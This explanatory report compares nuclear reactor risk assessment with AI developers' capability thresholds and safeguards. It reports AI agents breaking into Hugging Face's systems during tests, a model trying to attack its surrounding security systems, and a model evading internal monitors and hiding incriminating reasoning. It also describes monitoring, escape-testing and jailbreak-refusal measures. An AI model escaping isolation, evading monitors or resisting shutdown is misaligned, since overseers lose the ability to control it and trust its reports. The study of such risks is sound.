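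The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now says the study "almost died at birth" before the accident at Three Mile Island rescued it. The accident happened six months after the Lewis review and began with the kind of small leak and human error that Rasmussen's team had emphasised. But it could not show whether the team's estimate of the total probability of a core melt was right. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 years of operation for the largest commercial reactors, summed across plants. Over that period the team's central estimate implied a 1.5 percent chance of a core melt, and its upper limit about 7 percent. In 1989 the commission published a draft of a successor study covering five plants, and had outside experts review its methods.

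### Limits to compare the total with

Rasmussen's team left it to others to judge how much risk was acceptable. The NRC did so in a 1986 policy statement on safety goals. For a person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of a prompt death from all other accidents. For people in the wider area, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

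According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 study, Americans had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of dying in an accident each year. Based on that figure, the goal for prompt deaths allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.6 million.

Checking these goals directly requires a Level 3 assessment, with its weather and evacuation models, so the NRC later adopted two simpler limits as stand-ins. These are 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release, meaning one that happens before people nearby can leave. The sequence in the worked example is a thousand times below both, but the limits apply to the sum of all sequences. Rasmussen's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 for a core melt would meet the first limit, but the upper end of his range, 1 in 4,000, would not. White (2024) notes in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* that regulators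 have used the goals and stand-ins to inform decisions, not as requirements.

Aviation regulators limit the probability of each failure instead of the total probability. A failure that could destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", meaning no more than about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. European regulators' guidance bases this figure on past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of those caused by failures of the aircraft's systems. For new aircraft to do no worse, their systems could cause at most one such accident per 10 million flight hours. The regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided this limit equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

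A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can confirm the figure by test flights. Manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of parts, much as nuclear analysts do. They do not calculate a probability for software errors, because there is no accepted way to do so. Regulators instead require stricter development and checking for software whose errors would do more harm. The billion-hour figure therefore covers only some of the ways an aircraft's systems can fail.

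### Missing chains count as zero

The main weakness of PRA is that its estimate of total risk leaves out any chain of failures that nobody thought of, however likely that chain is.

Suppose the analyst in the worked example never considered that the steel vessel around the core might crack, letting water drain out faster than the pumps could replace it. If the real chance of this is 1 in a million a year, the true frequency of core damage is 1.1 in a million a year, eleven times the calculated figure. Better pumps would lower the calculated figure further but leave the true one almost unchanged, so the lower the reported total, the more confident the reader has to be that nothing is missing.

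Even if the crack were on the list, the analyst would still need to estimate its probability. Lewis and colleagues gave the failure of a reactor vessel as an example of an event for which there is no experience to judge the probability from. Kaplan and Garrick's catch-all category of "other" accidents raises the same problem.

Rasmussen's team admitted it could not prove that its list of accidents was complete, but thought a major omission unlikely. Its strongest argument was that it had worked backwards from the harm. A large release of radioactive material requires the fuel to melt, and fuel melts only if it gets too little cooling or produces too much heat. Because engineers know the physics, they can look for every route to those two conditions. The argument is much weaker for a technology whose worst outcomes nobody can trace to a few physical conditions.

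Lewis and colleagues agreed that no list could be complete in a mathematical sense, but they cared whether analysts could show that the omissions were small. By 1978 nobody had found a new sequence that would double or triple the study's estimate, and some members took this as evidence that any omissions were modest. Others had what the report calls a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method on a system as complex as a reactor to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was far below what experience had already shown.

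Analysts also leave out some dangers on purpose. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, complained that plant assessments covered damage to the reactor core but not to the used fuel stored in pools nearby. Rasmussen's team had looked at the pools and judged that accidental releases from them were unlikely and would be small.

Sabotage was harder to include because the team found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would try it. The 1986 safety goals excluded it for the same reason, according to Smith, Youngblood and colleagues (2021) in *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors*. The NRC deals with sabotage and the theft of nuclear material through deterministic security rules. A frequency drawn from past failures is also a poor guide to sabotage, because an attacker can study a plant's defences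 and look for a path the analysts missed.

### Ranking weaknesses when the total is unreliable

Defenders of PRA reply that it is useful even if nobody believes its estimate of total risk, because it shows which weaknesses matter most. Lewis and colleagues thought the study compared accident sequences better than it estimated their absolute probabilities. They recommended drawing the trees even where data were poor, and stating the limits of what was known without putting a number on everything.

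A ranking of accident sequences can be right even when the estimated total risk is badly wrong, because the same error can affect many sequences equally. If an analyst thinks all pumps are three times more reliable than they are, the estimated probability of every sequence that needs one pump failure is three times too low, but the order of those sequences does not change. Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to core melts in the pressurised-water plant was a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. By the time of the Lewis review, owners had dealt with the problem at the affected reactors without needing to know the true chance of a core melt.

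But a ranking can be wrong if the list leaves out important sequences, or if errors affect some sequences more than others. Analysts have far more data on pumps than on large fires, so they could rank fires near the bottom when they belong near the top. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. In March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its work, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks had set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling for one reactor, and its operators had to improvise to keep the core covered with water.

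## Whether AI capability thresholds act as design-basis criteria

AI developers set capability thresholds in advance without assigning them probabilities, much as engineers do with a reactor's design basis, the set of accidents that the plant must survive. But a capability threshold describes an ability that makes a model dangerous, not an accident that the model must survive.

### The thresholds in use

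OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could open up an unprecedented one. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs them during development.

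In biology and chemistry, OpenAI classes a model as High if it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with basic technical training in the subject, meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI compares that help with what tools available in 2021 could provide. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

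Anthropic also sets separate thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers models that could help stronger teams create new ones far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its earlier promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were not ready.

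The companies differ most on cybersecurity.

| Developer and version | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
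| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No cyber threshold | |

The same model could cross a formal cyber threshold at one company and none at another. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, which depends partly on likelihood, so anyone who applies it has to judge how likely the harm is, although the company gives no figure. OpenAI's thresholds refer only to what the model can do.

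### Comparing the parts

Reactor engineers start from a list of accidents, and AI developers start from something similar. For each area, OpenAI's staff write a threat model describing how severe harm could come about, and set the threshold at the ability that would make it possible. Google DeepMind also works backwards from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, as Collman, Rogero and Brewer note in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in April 2025.

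OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which areas to track, including whether the harm is plausible, severe, impossible to cause in the same way with existing tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. "Plausible" is close to what early reactor designers meant by "credible". They also considered likelihood, without calculating it, when choosing which accidents to design for.

OpenAI's fifth criterion is that tests can measure the capability. Nuclear engineers have no equivalent requirement, and they include a complete rupture of the largest pipe among their design-basis accidents even though nobody could test one in a full-size plant. OpenAI puts several dangers it does not yet understand well enough into "research categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds. One of these is a model that copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown. Some of the most feared dangers are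 therefore outside the part of the framework that most resembles a design basis.

OpenAI also makes pessimistic assumptions. Its staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of it. Pessimistic assumptions in a reactor calculation push the calculated temperature above the true one, so a pass is reassuring. But testers of a model see only the abilities they manage to bring out, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

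The two methods differ most in their acceptance criteria. A reactor's calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F, but an AI model is allowed to cross a capability threshold, and OpenAI wrote its framework expecting its models to do so. A model that reaches the High threshold must then have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and OpenAI has set no general limit that defines "sufficiently". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

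OpenAI asks its staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and how effective it should be. This is the framework's closest equivalent to the 2,200 °F limit. But the temperature limit applies to every plant with the same kind of fuel, while OpenAI's staff choose their levels for each release.

For a model that stays below a threshold, the threshold works like an acceptance criterion. In April 2025 OpenAI argued that its most advanced models were safe to release, in the areas it tracked, because they were not capable enough to pose severe risks even without safeguards. Low test results were the evidence of safety, as a low temperature is for a reactor. OpenAI could no longer make this argument for cybersecurity after February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as High in that area.

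For a model above a threshold, OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report, which is much closer to a design-basis analysis. They list the ways the harm could occur in a particular release, match each with safeguards, present evidence of how well the safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. Reactor engineers can calculate the cladding temperature from known physics, but OpenAI relies largely on tests in which people or other models try to get past the safeguards, so a later attacker may try something the testers did not.

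A plant owner who fails to meet the criteria answers to the NRC, whereas OpenAI decides under its own framework whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other company's.

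The probabilistic argument for that exception is that withholding help prevents less harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But the exception makes the requirement depend on what competitors do. Under nuclear rules, a reactor's owner cannot install fewer pumps just because a neighbouring plant has too few.

### The attacker as the design basis

American nuclear plants must withstand attacks as well as accidents. In Section 73.1 of its regulations, the NRC defines the "design basis threat" that plants must protect against. The attackers are well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and armed with automatic weapons and explosives. They may strike from several directions at once, with help from someone inside the plant. The regulation also covers an insider acting alone, bombs carried by land vehicle or boat, and a cyberattack. The NRC does not publish details such as the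 number of attackers.

Owners must protect the plant so that such an attack would not significantly damage the reactor core. The NRC does not estimate how often an attack would happen, but a 2005 law requires it to test plants' defences with mock attacks at least once every three years.

Misuse thresholds also specify how skilled the person misusing the model is. OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to a novice and its Critical threshold partly to an expert, and Anthropic distinguishes its CB thresholds in a similar way. Both companies choose a skill level without estimating how many people at that level want to cause mass harm. This resembles the design basis threat more than a list of pipe breaks.

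The NRC's design basis threat describes an attacker whom a nuclear plant must be able to defeat, while a misuse threshold describes a person whom the model would make dangerous. A developer has to treat that person as an attacker only when it designs safeguards to block the dangerous help. The equivalent of a design basis threat would state how skilled, patient and well-funded an attacker those safeguards must withstand. This matters because a safeguard that stops a novice working alone may fail against the same novice using a bypass method that an expert has published.

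The insider in the NRC's rule also has an AI counterpart in the misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI plans safeguards against such models as well as against malicious users. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its isolated research systems, reach the internet, and contact other models they are supposed to be cut off from. These exercises are much like the NRC's mock attacks, but a human insider's abilities are roughly predictable, while a new model's abilities are part of what the developer is trying to find out.

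The design basis threat also has limits that AI developers lack. Plant owners do not have to defend against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign army, because that is the government's job. Developers have no comparably clear line between the attackers they must stop and those the state must stop. Plant guards also defend one site and a known set of equipment. When someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the developer does not guard those computers and can only have the model refuse to help or detect the misuse in time.

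### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's April 2025 framework described the protection needed for a model that reached its High capability threshold, but OpenAI had not yet decided what a model at the Critical threshold would need. Its rule was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

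On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" that Astra, then still in development, had Critical cyber capabilities. It acted on the possibility without waiting for proof, as a deterministic analyst would with an uncertain value. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it worked autonomously as an agent, including during training.

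OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The reasons were the evidence about Astra and a July incident, not involving Astra, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

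Some of the new measures would be familiar to a reactor designer. OpenAI rebuilt its research networks so that a single breach would not by itself let a model reach the internet, a requirement close to the single-failure criterion. Automated monitors inspected the models' internal activity and actions, and were meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 percent of that used for the work it covered.

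OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, staff built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and combined them into working attacks.

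OpenAI decided at the same time that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The company had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added stricter limits for accounts that looked risky, and extended its monitoring to customers' use. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

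The release followed on September 3. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, users could at first use the model for defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits. Trusted users in a programme called Daybreak were to get wider access later.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models depends on what counts as a halt. It stopped some work on Astra and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. On August 28 it restarted the large training run, four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI said its new safety and security requirements were in place by then. But it had written those requirements itself in a few weeks. Its September 1 announcement gave test results but no minimum acceptable result.

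Without a stated limit, a reader cannot tell from a 91.5 percent refusal rate whether the safeguard is adequate. If each attempt had an independent 91.5 percent chance of being refused, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 percent. This is not an estimate of the real risk, because OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals and its test used requests chosen to be difficult. The Palo Verde analysis had a stated limit, so a reader could see that its result of 2,110 °F was below the 2,200 °F allowed.

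OpenAI also did not manage to update its framework before applying it to Astra, so it used the conditions it had published in April 2025. Two weeks earlier, on August 18, with Astra already under suspicion, OpenAI was still promising to "evolve" the document. Press coverage, including Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite.

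### Why nobody can close the list

Reactor designers have added to their list of accidents several times, but each time they could again treat it as complete enough to license a plant. Touzet and colleagues argue that developers cannot draw up a similarly complete list for advanced AI.

Touzet and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to define a complete and stable set of credible accidents for a general-purpose model, because people use the same model in many settings, new abilities appear that nobody planned, and developers understand little of how the model works inside. This difficulty alone makes frontier AI different from nuclear power only in degree. Nuclear engineers also overlooked accidents, including the station blackout, and still found their list of design-basis accidents useful.

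Their next reason is that a model, unlike a pipe, can find ways around a safety rule. In one form of this, called specification gaming, a model follows the wording of its instructions but defeats their purpose. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried.

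Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

Touzet and colleagues' remaining objection is that nobody can directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as losing control of a model. Researchers also don't know which measurable signs would show that such an outcome was close. Reactor engineers also have difficulty testing large pipe breaks, but they can use physics to scale up from smaller experiments. AI researchers have no comparable theory, which makes this the most serious of the three objections.

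The Hugging Face incident shows another way for a list to fail. OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that a model able to get past its isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But the matching safeguards applied to large-scale internal use, and the break-in happened during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Boeing's engineers made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX when they recognised a hazard but rated it too low.

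Touzet and colleagues conclude that developers need new kinds of AI system that can be proved safe, at least for harms so severe that their probability "must" be zero. Nuclear engineers do not meet this standard, since a design-basis analysis leaves some chance of worse accidents. Touzet and colleagues concede that nobody can yet supply such proofs, which they expect to become necessary at about the point where models are too capable, or too good at hiding their abilities, for tests to be informative.

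Collman and colleagues had made a similar criticism eight months earlier, after reviewing the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, and argue that the companies try to avoid the mines they can detect, make some effort to get better at detecting them, and do almost nothing about the rest. They cite Anthropic, which recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but made no commitments about them because it did not yet understand the ability well enough. They respond that poor understanding of a danger is not evidence that it is small.

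They also object that developers treat a test result as an upper bound on a model's ability when it is a lower bound, and that no framework requires an estimate of total risk. Their review covered OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023. In the version published the same month as the critique, OpenAI accepted that tests give a lower bound and required staff to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, but it still did not require probabilities.

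Collman and colleagues want companies to publish a number, even if it is a guess, so that others can criticise the reasoning behind it. The reactor estimates of the 1960s differed too widely to be useful, which is a reason for caution. But the demand is fair in one respect, because a company that continues development has implicitly judged the dangers outside its list to be acceptable, and outsiders cannot examine that judgement without a stated estimate. Collman and colleagues are not neutral reviewers, as they believe that building superintelligent AI at the current level of understanding would most likely end in disaster.

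### Where the analogy holds

The developers' main argument is that thresholds make a company decide what to do before it is under pressure. OpenAI points out that it published its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached dangerous levels, and that it strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models neared the High threshold for biology. Like other deterministic rules, thresholds can also be applied to harms that have never happened.

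The Astra case gives this argument some support. OpenAI accepted delays and extra costs when it only suspected that the model was Critical. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the threshold, because the company was also responding to the Hugging Face incident, which first prompted the two-week pause in training. A company with no threshold might have paused too, but it would have had a harder time explaining to its staff or anyone else why a result on a hacking test should delay a product.

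Capability thresholds are closer to the thresholds in European chemical-safety law than to anything in reactor rules. Under the European Union's Seveso III directive, a site that holds 10 tonnes of chlorine or more must have a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes, its operator must also give the authorities a safety report showing that it has identified the major dangers and taken the necessary measures. The tonnage measures a source of danger, involves no probability and does not show that the site is safe, but it determines which operators must produce evidence of safety.

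Capability thresholds work like the quantity thresholds for hazardous sites. A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold is like a site that reaches 25 tonnes of a hazardous substance, and the Safeguards Report is like the operator's safety report. Capability thresholds resemble a design basis in that the dangers are chosen in advance, and for misuse the choice of attacker is fairly similar too. The analogy fails for the acceptance criterion and the proof that it has been met, which come after the threshold and which OpenAI has left largely to its own judgement. It is weakest for harm that a model causes by itself, because nobody can specify the model's future abilities in the way the NRC specifies an attacker's weapons.

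A company could therefore have well-chosen thresholds and still lack an adequate demonstration of safety, just as a chemical site can weigh its chlorine accurately and store it unsafely. OpenAI has since put more emphasis on the demonstration. In November 2026 it described new safety cases and a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. It also said it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model could meet the company's safety standards.

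InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman had proposed industry-wide limits. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. For the first limit, the evidence would focus on whether people could still monitor the models. This would tie the threshold to proof more closely than the 2025 framework does, but OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

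For the proposed yardstick, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. Unlike the existing thresholds, perplexity reflects general ability and is not specific to weapons or hacking, so a limit based on it would not correspond to any particular accident or attacker. It would also be harder to apply than a limit in tonnes. Pachocki accepts that laboratories' perplexity figures are difficult to compare and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures, but they come from internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

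## Bounding a model's capability or estimating it with stated uncertainty

Analysts need a figure for a reactor's cladding temperature or a model's hacking skill before they can compare it with a limit. In conservative bounding, they make every assumption pessimistic, so that the true value should be no worse than the result. In a best estimate plus uncertainty (BEPU) analysis, they calculate the most realistic value and state a confidence bound around it. Nuclear engineers started with bounding and have largely moved towards BEPU. AI developers mostly use bounding to decide how dangerous a model is, although researchers have begun to publish estimates with ranges.

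### From Appendix K to realistic calculation

The eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* requires pessimistic assumptions at almost every step of calculating a large pipe break. Analysts must allow for extra reactor power and extra heat from radioactive decay, and assume that the hot zirconium never runs short of steam to react with. If a patch of cladding dries out while water is rushing from the pipe, they may not assume that it gets wet again before the pumps start to refill the core, even if their calculation shows that it would. If the water then rises through the core at less than an inch a second, they must assume that only steam cools the rods.

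These rules date from 1974, when engineers knew little about how well emergency cooling would work. Over the next 14 years, experiments showed that the cladding would stay much cooler than the calculations predicted. In a rule published in the Federal Register (1988), the NRC kept the limits but let owners use either Appendix K or a realistic computer model. Owners who chose the realistic model had to check it against experiments, estimate the uncertainty in its results, and show a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits.

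Realistic analysis gave owners room to produce more power. Suppose an Appendix K calculation gives a highest cladding temperature of 2,150 °F, against the limit of 2,200 °F, while a realistic calculation of the same accident gives 1,500 °F with an upper bound of 1,800 °F. The same plant now has 400 degrees to spare instead of 50, so its owner can run the fuel harder until the calculated temperature approaches the limit again. The NRC expected some owners to raise total power by up to about 5 percent, and estimated the savings at $18 million to $127 million per plant.

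The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) let reactor owners who still used Appendix K assume less than 102 percent of licensed power if they showed that their instruments measured power accurately enough. Travers (2000), in *Final Rule*, told the commissioners that this would allow small but cost-effective power increases.

Some people worried about giving up safety margin. Before the 1988 rule, Commissioner Asselstine asked the public whether the rule should require a fixed amount of pessimism, and whether the NRC should forbid power increases until it had settled its open questions about severe accidents. He was concerned that a more powerful reactor holds more radioactive material that could escape if the core melted. The commission replied that the increase would be less than 5 percent, which was negligible compared with the uncertainty in how much would escape.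 It declined to require a fixed amount of pessimism because the rule was meant to produce realistic results.

Another critic argued that the NRC was changing the rule only to save money, and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The commission answered that the margins had served the public well in 1974, but that research had since reduced the uncertainty and the money could buy more safety elsewhere. It also made a probabilistic argument for relaxing the deterministic rule, saying that a large break was so unlikely that the choice of calculation would have little effect on the risk to the public.

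The critics could have made a stronger argument, because excess margin also covers mistakes that nobody has found yet. The 1988 rule shows how margin covered a known one. Many owners used the Dougall-Rohsenow formula to calculate how well steam and water cool very hot metal. Research had shown that it dangerously overstated the cooling in some conditions. The NRC let owners keep using it in calculations it had already approved, because the rest of each calculation was pessimistic enough to keep the overall result safe. An owner would lose this permission by changing the calculation so that the highest calculated temperature fell by 50 °F or more. An owner who uses the whole margin to raise power has less left to absorb the next error of this kind.

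### Four levels of pessimism

The IAEA's guide SSG-2, *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, describes four ways to do the calculation. They differ in which parts are pessimistic.

| Option | Computer model | Safety equipment assumed to work | Starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
| Combined | Realistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
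| Best estimate plus uncertainty | Realistic | Pessimistic | Realistic, with some unfavourable values |
| Realistic | Realistic | Realistic | Realistic |

Analysts who choose the fully realistic option do not quantify the uncertainty. The IAEA considers this option suitable for studying accidents beyond the design basis and for checking how well a plant's ordinary controls handle disturbances.

The IAEA now advises against the fully conservative option in most cases. Pessimistic assumptions can hide important physical effects, and assumptions about different quantities can cancel each other out. It can also be hard to tell which assumption is pessimistic. At some plants, for example, losing one pump is worse than losing half of them.

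The IAEA makes an exception for cases where scientific knowledge and experiments are limited, which fairly describes frontier AI. It also notes that analysts tend to mix the methods, using realistic inputs where they have plenty of data and pessimistic ones where they have little.

Even in a BEPU analysis, engineers usually assume the state of the safety equipment instead of giving it a probability. Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026), in *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*, show how much this assumption can affect the result. They simulated a modest pipe break in a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor. If only the low-pressure pumps worked, the chance of staying within the study's temperature limit was 83 percent. But that equipment state had a probability of only 0.12 percent, and when every state was weighted by its probability, the chance was 99.98 percent.

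### Why 59 runs are enough

A realistic model of a pipe break has many uncertain inputs, such as the size of the break and how soon the pumps start. Yu and colleagues listed 46. In each run, the computer picks a random value for every input from its plausible range and calculates the highest temperature reached. The analyst then has to derive an upper bound on that temperature from a set of runs.

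The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) accepts a bound that covers 95 percent of the possible results. The agency's staff chose 95 percent mainly because engineers already used it in similar calculations.

Let T be the temperature that 95 percent of all possible runs would stay below. The analyst does not know T, but does know that any single random run has a 0.95 chance of falling below it. If the runs are independent, the chance that all N of them fall below T is 0.95 multiplied by itself N times. The chance that the hottest run reaches T or more is therefore:

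Confidence = 1 − 0.95ᴺ

The probability that the hottest run covers at least 95 percent of the possible results is 94.9 percent for 58 runs and 95.2 percent for 59. An analyst who reports the hottest of 59 runs therefore meets what engineers call the 95/95 rule, which requires 95 percent confidence of covering at least 95 percent of the results. The rule follows from a theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks and holds for any number of uncertain inputs with any distributions. According to *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, the method became popular because it is simple and suits existing regulation. Bounding two results at once, such as temperature and oxidation, takes 93 runs.

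Shockling tested the rule on about 2,700 simulated pipe breaks in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a 2015 paper from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse. Because the set was large, he treated it as the whole population, with a true 95th percentile of 1,771 °F. He then drew 59 results at random, took the highest, and repeated this 10,000 times. These maximums averaged 1,921 °F, which was 150 degrees too high. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, also found that taking the highest of 59 runs tends to overstate the 95th percentile substantially.

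About 5 percent of Shockling's answers were still too low, as the theory predicts. More runs do not change that share, but they make the errors smaller in both directions. With 181 runs, where the fifth-highest result gives the 95/95 bound, the average answer was only about 70 degrees too high. Shockling points out that larger samples benefit both regulators, who want to avoid serious underestimates, and plant owners, who want to avoid needless restrictions.

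His main warning is that the 95/95 statement covers only the results the computer model would give, and the model is never a perfect copy of the reactor. Engineers therefore build deliberate pessimism into the model to compensate for its faults, and somebody has to judge whether that is enough.

### No successes in ten attempts

The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models. Suppose that testers ask a model to carry out a cyberattack ten times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest success rate that the testers cannot exclude with 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

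(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that fails ten times out of ten could therefore still succeed about one time in four.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The row for 59 attempts corresponds to the 95/95 rule described earlier. If 59 random reactor runs all stay below the temperature limit, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of possible runs would exceed it.

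A 5 percent chance matters more for an AI model than for a pipe break, because a pipe breaks at most once but an attacker can ask a model for help repeatedly. If the true success rate is at the top of the range in the table, an attacker who makes as many independent attempts as the testers did has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate is probably lower, because the top of the range is the worst case the evidence allows. But to show that a determined attacker will fail, testers have to make many more attempts than they expect the attacker to make.

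The calculation also assumes that the attempts are a random sample of the situations that matter. Reactor analysts draw their runs from ranges they have defined in advance, but people testing AI models choose tasks by hand. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how hard this choice is with a test in which a model has to find and use a software flaw. If the flaw appeared in the model's training data, the model may remember the attack. If it did not, the model may still look the flaw up online. Cutting off internet access prevents this, but real attackers have internet access, so the test no longer resembles a real attack. A thousand attempts at such a test would give a precise success rate for a situation that may never arise.

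### How developers bound capability

AI developers cannot calculate a worst case from physical laws, so they try to produce one in testing, which they call elicitation. Staff take a version of the model that rarely refuses, give it tools such as a web browser and a place to run code, write careful instructions, allow it many attempts, and count the best result. They may also train it further on the dangerous task.

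OpenAI went furthest with this before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, so OpenAI staff first trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold. This is much stronger evidence than a test of the unmodified model, but it shows only what one team managed with the methods and computing power it had.

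When results are unclear, developers can treat a model as having reached a capability threshold if they cannot rule out that it has. Anthropic did this on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Under its policy at the time, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon with Opus 4's help scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. It applied the ASL-3 protections and said it could relax them if later evidence showed they were unnecessary.

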